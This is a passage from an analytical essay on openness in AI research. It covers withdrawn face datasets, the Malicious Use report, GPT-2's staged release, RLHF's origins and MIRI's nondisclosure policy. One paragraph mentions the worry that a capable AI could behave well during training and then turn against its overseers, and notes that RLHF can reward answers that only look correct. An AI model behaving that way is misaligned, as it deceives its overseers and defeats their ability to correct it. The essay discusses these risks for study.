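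*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) treats the removal as a response to criticism, since the end of a competition is not a common reason to delete data. Microsoft didn't clearly tell researchers to stop using the images. It left only filler text on the website and removed the licence, which had allowed non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution.

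By then many people had copies. Within days of the June report, someone put the files on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers, and Harvey counted 44 downloads by 10 June. A face recognition competition that October offered entrants 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the collection. According to Harvey, Microsoft researchers published a paper in November that used the images and released a smaller version of the set.

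Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the 1,404 papers that cited the collection or something derived from it. They found 54 uses in papers from 2020, which suggests about 270 among all the citing papers from that year. Some of those projects may have started before the withdrawal. But the original images were still available from two sites, and five edited versions were also online.

Trained models were another way around the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the restriction to non-commercial research, and the other 18 had licences allowing commercial use. A company that could not lawfully train a product on the images could therefore download a model that someone else had trained on them. In an online discussion of such models, one person said nearly everyone assumes that data licences don't cover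 trained models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues caution that their evidence of actual commercial use is anecdotal.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four GitHub projects were still using the collection in December 2022. The number appears to have fallen, but the paper used a different search method and may have missed some of the 21.

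Researchers were still using the images in 2026. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses an edited version and acknowledges that nobody in it gave individual consent. *FunFace* (2026) describes a new way to train face recognition systems and includes results from the withdrawn images "to enable fair comparison with prior work". This complicates Bostrom's suggestion that another data set may serve just as well. A substitute may be equally good for training, but researchers comparing a new method with an older one need to test both on the same data.

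### Why closing later does not work for faces

Under Bostrom's plan to open early and close late, a laboratory can keep its newer discoveries private, and the older ones it has published lose value as the field advances. But released photographs can become more useful to others as algorithms improve, so the people in them may face a greater risk years later.

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a smaller collection that academics released in 2007, illustrates this. In 2010 the best system could correctly judge whether two pictures from the collection showed the same person 84.5% of the time, and by 2021 the figure was 99.9%. Companies accounted for only three of the 38 results on the collection's website from before 2014, but 41 of the 49 from after 2016. In 2019 its creators added a warning against using it to vouch for commercial products.

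A developer deciding whether to release personal data has to consider what people may later be able to do with it, as well as what they can do now. The developer also can't rely on correcting a mistake, since *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) calls it "nearly impossible" for researchers to keep control of a data set after releasing it openly.

Some critics of these collections oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) documents misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, but argues that closing a data set after such an audit is "often a step backwards". Companies hold similar collections that outsiders cannot inspect, and closing the public one does little to solve the underlying problems. Peng and colleagues suggest that creators of risky data sets decide each access request individually. This would give auditors access without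 giving everyone a copy, though a recipient could still leak the data.

### Training data in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) finds that most of the best-known collections of real faces have disappeared from their original sites, although people often redistribute them elsewhere. Leading computer vision conferences now caution researchers against using withdrawn data. The paper proposes training on computer-generated faces instead, which would avoid exposing real people but could still help build surveillance systems.

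Access can also end without any announcement. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) studies a copy of WebFace42M, a newer face collection, that its researchers downloaded from the official site in December 2024. The download page had stopped working by June 2025, but they still had their copy. Withdrawal thus tends to favour people who downloaded the data early, or who are willing to use an unofficial copy, over newcomers who follow the rules.

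Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also become more secretive about their training data. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-2's training text, as Linklaters' *Ovid’s Unicorns* notes. An article on FT Chinese, online by November 2024, says that AI researchers once often disclosed their training data in journals, so others could look for flaws in it. It says the leading companies now tend to withhold even the details of their data, to protect themselves from copyright lawsuits and keep an advantage over competitors.

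Competition gives companies a reason to keep the data itself secret, as Lawrence's account of Google and Facebook would predict. Copyright also discourages them from describing the data, since a list of sources could help an author sue. Bostrom's remark about single applications doesn't fit the text used to train language models either, because that text supports a very wide range of uses.

If a training set is kept secret, strangers can't copy people's personal information from it, but those people also can't find out that they are in it. Harvey could identify 798 journalists in MS-Celeb-1M because Microsoft had published the data. A writer who suspects that a company has trained a chatbot on her books or private messages usually has no published data to search.

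## Trained models: the 2018 Malicious Use report and GPT-2

A company that keeps its training data secret can still give away most of what its system learned from that data by publishing the trained model. Bostrom's list of kinds of openness did not include trained models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave a reason to consider them separately: a finished model may be most useful to criminals and propagandists who could never have built one. OpenAI staff helped write that report. A year later, the company announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, citing the danger of misuse.

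### From rival developers to misuse

Twenty-six people wrote the Malicious Use report, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Two of them, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, also wrote about superintelligence with Bostrom, but this report covers only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and only its deliberate use to undermine others' security. Brundage and colleagues call races in which competing groups neglect safety "real, important, and urgent", but leave them out.

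One of the Malicious Use report's main examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal message to trick a particular victim into revealing a password or sending money. It works better than mass-produced fraud, but somebody has to research each victim, so criminals reserve it for valuable targets. If a program did the research and writing, one person could attack thousands of people, including many who had not been worth the trouble before, without needing to speak their language.

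A rival laboratory may need only a paper to reproduce a system, as Facebook's copy of AlphaGo Zero showed. A swindler has no researchers or hardware, so what matters to him about a publication is how much of the work others have already done. Training is often the most expensive part of that work.

### How the skill requirement falls

Brundage and colleagues present a diagram of increasing openness, which runs from a vague description of a laboratory's achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program written for human readers), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The skill needed to reproduce the capability falls as openness increases, and they add in the text that the need for computing power falls too. Sharing less therefore makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and hinders legitimate uses.

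The diagram is only a sketch, and Brundage and colleagues ask whether anyone could say more exactly how much skill and computing power each kind of release demands. It also puts source code and trained models at the same point, although they spare the recipient different things. The copies of AlphaGo Zero suggest a finer division:

| What an outsider receives | What the outsider still needs |
|---|---|
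| A description of the result | A method, a program, training data and hardware for training |
| A paper or pseudocode | A program, training data and hardware for training |
| Source code | Training data and hardware for training |
| A trained model with code to run it | Hardware to run it and some programming skill |
| An account with a service that runs the model | Nothing else |

The last row doesn't fit the diagram, because a company that sells a service may disclose nothing about how its system works and still let people with no technical skill use it.

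Brundage and colleagues use voice synthesis as their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, because a program that imitates a particular person's voice would help with fraud and disinformation. The company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer such imitation as a service. If it kept its model private but let any customer copy any voice, a fraudster could use the service and would have little reason to want the model. Brundage and colleagues also see some value in openness here, since security researchers could use the same program to test an organisation's defences.

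Their other example, deepfakes, had spread before they finished writing. In late 2017 people began using face-swapping programs to make fake pornographic videos, which they posted on Reddit. After extensive press coverage, Reddit and other sites cracked down on the videos and discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues concede that the crackdown was only partly successful, but think it probably slowed the spread of the program among less sophisticated users. They offer no figures, but the claim is plausible because a small obstacle matters most to people who can't get around it themselves.

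### Ways to share less

Brundage and colleagues propose several arrangements for further study. Under the first, a laboratory would assess a capability's risks before publishing it and decide how much to reveal. Computer security researchers already do something similar. They often publish a demonstration that an attack is possible instead of a working tool, and they give the maker of faulty software time to fix it before they describe the fault. The analogy is weaker for fake voices and text, because a software update can't make people less credulous. Brundage and colleagues expect protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from attack.

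Another option is central access, in which a provider runs the system on its own computers and customers use it without receiving the code. The provider can limit how fast customers use it, which makes mass attacks harder, and can forbid malicious uses in its terms. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs, and well-meaning researchers lose the chance to examine it directly. Some people at the workshop considered the concentration of power among a few providers the biggest threat from AI, and Musk had founded OpenAI partly to prevent such concentration.

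A laboratory could also share dangerous work only with organisations that have good security and perhaps agree to random inspections. If those organisations concluded that wider release would do no harm, the laboratory would publish the work.

All three arrangements could suit a company that only wants to protect its products. In a note in the report, Brundage and colleagues warn against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They observe that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues ask anyone who adopts new restrictions to state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them.

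Brundage and colleagues also doubt that restricting code would stop everyone, because some developers will not comply and attackers with enough money and motivation can steal what they need. They are more hopeful that a combination of better security, careful disclosure and earlier warnings could hold back less capable attackers.

Three OpenAI employees summarised the report for the company in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). They recommended considering risk assessment and selective sharing. They didn't mention central access, which OpenAI later built its business on.

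### OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

GPT-2 generated text by predicting one word after another. It could continue almost any opening passage, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good result. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

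OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper, a program for generating text and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. OpenAI thus made separate decisions about items that Krakovna had grouped in one class of technical information.

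In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to gain time for public discussion. It called the decision an experiment and cited its 2018 Charter, where it had said it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats the Malicious Use report as part of the lead-up to the GPT-2 decision. The author lists support this account, since Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage appear on both the report and the GPT-2 announcement. The announcement also lists Sutskever, who had told Musk three years earlier that OpenAI need not share its science.

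Shevlane explains that withholding a model was a major departure because AI researchers usually publish a trained model for the same reason they publish a paper. The model is the best description of itself, and other scientists can use it to check the results. People therefore treat AI systems at first as scientific knowledge, not as potentially hazardous machines, which gives the systems what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity" as they spread around the world.

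Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, quotes Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who had reservations about the change. Cammarata described much discussion inside and outside the company. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly, and had seen people who initially favoured release soften their views as they weighed the benefits and dangers. But he was sad that tinkerers who could have built something with GPT-2 now couldn't.

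### The dispute over the decision

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described a field divided between those who thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and those who thought it was a publicity stunt.

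Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, made a more careful case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang (2019) distinguishes destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anybody from fallout, so society has to restrict access to them. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, but Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows what it can do.

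Zhang also worried that withholding models would harm science. Researchers can build on a published model instead of repeating the work, and they can check whether it does what its makers claim. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. He argued that none of the samples OpenAI had shared were good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The correct set was much closer in quality to the stories OpenAI had picked out.

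Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered in the same magazine. He worried less about single convincing articles than about astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. When somebody submitted masses of fake comments to an American regulator in favour of ending net neutrality, their nearly identical wording exposed them. GPT-2 could write as many short, varied comments as anyone wanted. Zelikman thought scepticism would be a poor defence because nearly all human communication depends on language, whereas people who learn to distrust photographs can still communicate. If readers could no longer tell whether a comment came from a person, websites might have to abolish anonymity.

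He conceded that somebody would probably put an equivalent model online within a few months. Large companies and governments, which might gain the most from misusing such a model, could also build their own. He saw the benefit of withholding the model as giving lawmakers some time and forcing researchers to discuss the problem while the stakes were still fairly low.

Their positions were closer than their articles' titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, as long as the developer committed to a release date. Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to have the model for approved research. Zhang's main remedy, public awareness, doesn't strictly require a release, since OpenAI could warn people by showing them what the model wrote. Zhang replied that products and art made with open models reach many people who never read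 a research announcement. This is a fair point, but products and art made with the smaller models could reach those people too.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and after February it released the larger ones gradually. It called this a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the company's account of the process:

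| 2019 | Parameters in the newly public model | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, and the first version of the report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

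OpenAI originally listed the three smaller GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The date of the final release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI spaced out the releases so that it could study each model before releasing a larger one, and so that other people had time to prepare. In May, it also reasoned that many others could already train a model about as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

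Meanwhile, OpenAI tried the selective sharing that the Malicious Use report had proposed, giving researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas access to the unreleased models. Some partners received a model under an agreement that forbade commercial use. Others could only generate text through a secure interface, a small-scale form of central access. Solaiman and colleagues report that reaching terms that satisfied everyone took extensive negotiation. Such negotiation would be a problem for a laboratory working with hundreds of outside groups.

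Other developers also withheld models. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar model that specialised in fake news, and initially kept its largest versions private. Hugging Face also decided not to release some of its models. Staged release depends on such restraint, because one developer can defeat its purpose by publishing an equivalent model.

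### Rebuilding the model and its data

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The withheld training data was not much of an obstacle, because OpenAI had revealed that it collected web pages from Reddit links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University used this method to build a dataset, which they published as OpenWebText. They also released a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it was feasible, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

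Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had more trouble reproducing GPT-2. The paper left some details unclear, but he matched his code to it as closely as he could, and he had about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than OpenAI's machine.

His results, given in an *Addendum* to his account of the project, were still far worse than GPT-2's. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model had one of 109. He blamed differences in his settings and training procedure, and doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2.

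Leahy had intended to publish the model, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He thought even a poor model might be a shortcut, since someone could save a good deal of computing by improving it instead of starting from scratch. By the same reasoning, any trained model gives its recipients both a working system and a head start on a better one.

His failure supports the idea that skill matters even when someone has the paper and the hardware. The successful replications show that the skill wasn't rare. OpenAI's staged release delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by six to nine months, about as long as DeepMind's silence had delayed a public version of AlphaGo Zero. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it completed the staged release mainly to give the field a full test case.

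### What OpenAI found about misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divide potential attackers into three groups: people with little skill, people who can program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no evidence that anyone was writing the necessary code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by May.

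In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring about the first two groups, who often discuss their plans in public, but we can learn very little from it about the third, which Solaiman and colleagues say is hard to observe. They also say that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

The finding also can't settle the dispute over whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2. If nobody misused the model, that may be because the delay helped or because the model was never very dangerous. For most of the period people could download only the smaller versions, and OpenAI published the finding on the day it released the largest.

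The partners' experiments were more informative about what the model could do. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on a ten-point scale, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story sounded plausible. This counts against Zhang's hope that people would easily become sceptical, although these readers had not had long to get used to machine-written news.

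OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the last one. By the same measure, however, the August release appears to have raised the risk more than three times as much as the November release. A laboratory that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised collection of text. They used extremist writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and the resulting models could produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch, but it requires either the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

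OpenAI hoped that detection programs would limit the damage. Its best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which is too low to rely on when few posts are machine-written. If 100 out of 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, and the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind, it will catch 95 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human. OpenAI estimated that a practical system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

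The GROVER team also argued that developers should release strong generators so that others could defend themselves, having found that its largest model was good at recognising text from GROVER models. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to generate text. Defenders may need many samples of a generator's output more than the generator itself. OpenAI had released such samples in May, six months before the full model.

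### What a trained model adds to a paper

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three hazards that help connect these findings to what OpenAI published. A product hazard is software that even people with minimal technical ability can use directly for harm. A data hazard is detailed material, such as a model, training data or code, that helps people who have some technical ability but lack first-rate researchers. An attention hazard arises when research alerts people to a harmful possibility they hadn't considered.

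GPT-2's weights were mainly a data hazard, since a person needed some programming skill to run or fine-tune them. But in 2019 a programmer named Adam King put the released models on a website, Talk to Transformer, where anyone could type a sentence and read the continuation. Once weights are public, one person with that skill can turn them into a product for everyone else. A paper can lead to the same result, but someone first has to replicate the model, which Leahy tried and failed to do.

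OpenAI reduced the data hazard by withholding the weights, but its warnings probably increased the attention hazard. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early forum discussion of misuse to media coverage of the announcement. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that precautions against one hazard can conflict with those against another. Keeping quiet about a danger avoids giving criminals ideas, but also gives websites and telephone companies less reason to prepare.

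Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn against treating a lack of misuse as proof of safety. Attackers first have to learn about a capability, then make it usable, and then find it worth the effort. A capability that nobody has misused might be at any point in this process. For example, a technique for changing people's expressions in videos had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. They call the process an access ratchet, because wider access can't usually be undone. Publishing weights widens access a lot at once, and this is hard to undo because every recipient can keep a copy.

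### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and in 2020 began selling central access to it. Customers could send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply without obtaining the weights. Shevlane, whose thesis devotes a chapter to the service, later helped establish the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer lets people use a system but controls how they use, modify or copy it.

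A staged release only postpones a permanent decision, whereas a provider that hosts the model can block a customer or change the rules after discovering a problem. However, outside researchers can study only what the provider allows, and the approach works only while the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service in 2022, intending to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

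Commercial motives can favour either secrecy or release. The Malicious Use report warned that companies might disguise commercial secrecy as caution. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He explained that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted from the Musk lawsuit in Willison 2026).

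OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. When asked about releasing weights in early 2025, Altman said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison 2025). In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, Lambert reported that OpenAI was preparing its first language model with public weights since GPT-2, and that its chief operating officer said developers and business customers had asked for one.

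By then, releasing weights had become so common that many people used "open" mainly to mean that. *Open for Business* (2023) criticizes companies for applying the word to widely different offerings, often as marketing. Newer classifications, such as the Model Openness Framework (2024) and "Unbundling AI Openness" (2025), therefore treat weights, code and data separately. Under such a scheme, GPT-2 in November 2019 had public weights but largely private training data, a combination that one could not describe using Bostrom's list.

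## Safety techniques: training from human feedback

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot far more popular than its predecessor GPT-3. OpenAI trained it from human feedback, a method that safety researchers had published five years earlier as a way to make AI systems do what people want. This history is a good test of Bostrom's most confident judgment, that sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't give away too much else. Training from human feedback had effects beyond safety, and people who worry about AI still disagree about how large they were.

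### Why safety work seems safe to share

A developer that prevents a disaster protects everyone, including rivals that contributed nothing. Safety is therefore a public good, and a company acting alone will probably spend too little on it. Bostrom expected outsiders to make up part of the shortfall and to correct developers' optimism about their own systems. He compared this correction to a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists debate with the researchers whether the work is wise.

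A race gives developers another reason to publish safety methods, one that Bostrom doesn't mention. The winner's precautions determine what happens to everyone, and the winner may be careless. A careless developer won't spend a year inventing a control method, but it may use one that somebody else has already published and tested, especially if the method is free to copy and takes few resources to use.

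Bostrom suggests in a note that safety work may be harder than capability work to divide among many independent researchers. If so, opening up the whole field would speed up capability research more than safety research, even if every safety paper were harmless in itself.

### How people teach a machine what they want

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. The rules of Go determine the score, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind had people judge the system's behaviour instead.

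The system first produces two short samples of behaviour, and a person picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each sample a score, *r*, that predicts such choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(r_A) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)]

If the reward model gives attempts A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. When the person picks B anyway, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The original system then trains on the reward model's scores, which can cover millions of attempts, and people compare some of the new attempts. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. With a language model, people compare two answers to the same request.

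Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to do what people approve of. Its main weakness is that people may approve of an answer that looks right but isn't. Christiano expected this problem from the start. He also worried that a capable system might behave well throughout training and then act against its overseers too quickly for them to respond.

### From a safety project to a product

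In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on the method despite these flaws. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic version worked so that people would start working on fixes. One candidate was debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge directly.

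Christiano had first considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models in mid-2017 looked too weak to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team in 2018. It finished its first language project in 2019, while others at the company were working on GPT-2. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. A follow-up paper improved the results until the method seemed ready for commercial use, and some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to OpenAI's products.

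Research on training from human feedback led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, human feedback made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

This didn't require publication at OpenAI, because its safety researchers and product developers worked for the same company. Publication matters to the argument only as far as it helped other laboratories with safety or with building competing products.

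### The dispute over acceleration

Christiano argues that training from human feedback had substantial safety benefits. Once researchers have built the technique, they can study its failures much better and replace speculation with examples. More ambitious proposals, including debate, use the same technical components. He also thinks that safety researchers learn from getting a method to work in practice, and that a community that avoided all useful work would be bad at engineering when it mattered.

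His critics reply that the method made AI more profitable. One reader of his post estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The reader credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, which they saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano disagreed. He thought OpenAI would have had similar success if it had trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations written by people. He thought it mattered more that the chatbot was easy to use and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

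Readers commenting on Christiano's post discuss two earlier OpenAI models that offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the newer model. But the older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to a simpler use of feedback and gives little evidence about the value of feedback as a whole. The two models may also have differed in their original training data.

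Another reader pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after human feedback. If so, human feedback made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, but his account of Sydney's training relied on another commentator's guesses.

The two sides came closer to agreement when they discussed numbers. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that the extra money might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He thought cancelling ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic expected a larger effect, because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. He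 also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano makes a "wild guess" that his own work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Nobody has data that could confirm these figures, and Christiano was assessing his own career. The critic's argument also relied on the success of ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. It is hard to say how much of that success ChatGPT would have had with a different training method.

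The work's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. Christiano believes that John Schulman, whose team he credits with building ChatGPT, would have used the same method or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that the work would speed up commercial AI. Another reader pointed out that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano also deserves less credit for its benefits. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, and in a different way, still matters, which is reasonable but applies equally to the harm.

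Christiano makes one more argument that would justify even a considerable acceleration. If developers had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can experiment on systems that are close to being dangerous, so he would rather see steady progress than a delay followed by a jump. A reader objected that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush once they knew how capable AI was, but Christiano's argument rests on the assumption that they won't.

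As for publication itself, the critic claimed that before ChatGPT the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own system for training on human feedback was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. This overlooks DeepMind, which presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper and had since hired Irving, who worked on Sparrow. So for five years the method seems to have spread mainly with the people who had developed it, although anyone could read the papers. ChatGPT then showed every competitor how valuable the method was, and they could learn how to use it from the papers. ChatGPT probably did more to speed up the race than the papers had.

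The safety benefits came more slowly. Christiano says the most convincing argument against the value of his work is that most of the research building on it didn't work very well with GPT-3. He still defends the decision, but he doesn't accept that progress on human feedback is automatically progress on safety. He writes that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

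### MIRI stops publishing by default

Some safety researchers had decided before ChatGPT that they couldn't predict spillover well enough to keep publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had worked on the theory of safe AI for years. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

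Soares wrote that MIRI was trying to become less confused about what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with human goals. He used two pieces of mathematics to explain why sharing such work might be harmless or dangerous. Interval arithmetic replaces each approximate number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were similar, Soares argued, the institute should spread them as widely as possible.

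Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A successful theory of alignment might likewise suggest new ways to build powerful AI five or ten years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time.

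This reasoning conflicts with Bostrom's advice to publish early and close later. Bostrom was concerned about the front-runner's lead, which an old discovery that everyone knows doesn't affect. Soares worried about speeding up capability research, and a discovery has more time to do that if AGI is far away. He acknowledged that his worry matters less if AGI is near, because capability researchers would have no time to build on MIRI's theories. Basic theory may therefore be riskiest to publish early, when Bostrom thought openness did the least harm.

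MIRI also expected secrecy to make its staff more productive. Researchers who feared that an idea might be dangerous avoided thinking about it, and they reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. Secrecy also meant that they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to strangers. Soares compared MIRI's work at the time to Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. The evidence for greater productivity was the researchers' own reports.

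The announcement itself sets out most of the objections. Secrecy would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, get scientific criticism and work with people elsewhere on the same problems. Other groups might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew, and a result released late would leave them less time to build on it. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought the faster research would outweigh them.

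Soares's argument is weakest on outside criticism. Bostrom wanted outsiders involved because developers can easily fool themselves about safety, and he warned that most groups will think themselves unusually responsible. MIRI had no powerful system to release, so its mistakes were less dangerous than a large laboratory's, but a theory that only its supporters examine can still go wrong for years. Soares also claimed that MIRI's current results were of little use to anyone and that they might be dangerous, and these claims are in some tension. He could answer that the danger would come later, but then the policy's immediate benefit was mostly the time it saved.

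Some people welcomed MIRI's decision. When Bensinger shared it on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Ben Pace called it "quite sensible" because it would help researchers concentrate. In Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said it seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences. But the policy also hides most of that data, since outsiders can't compare the research MIRI did in private with what it would have done in public. In 2018 MIRI thought its time was better spent on research, but by 2024 it was turning to policy work and outreach, judging by a reader's response to its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

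### How much spillover is too much

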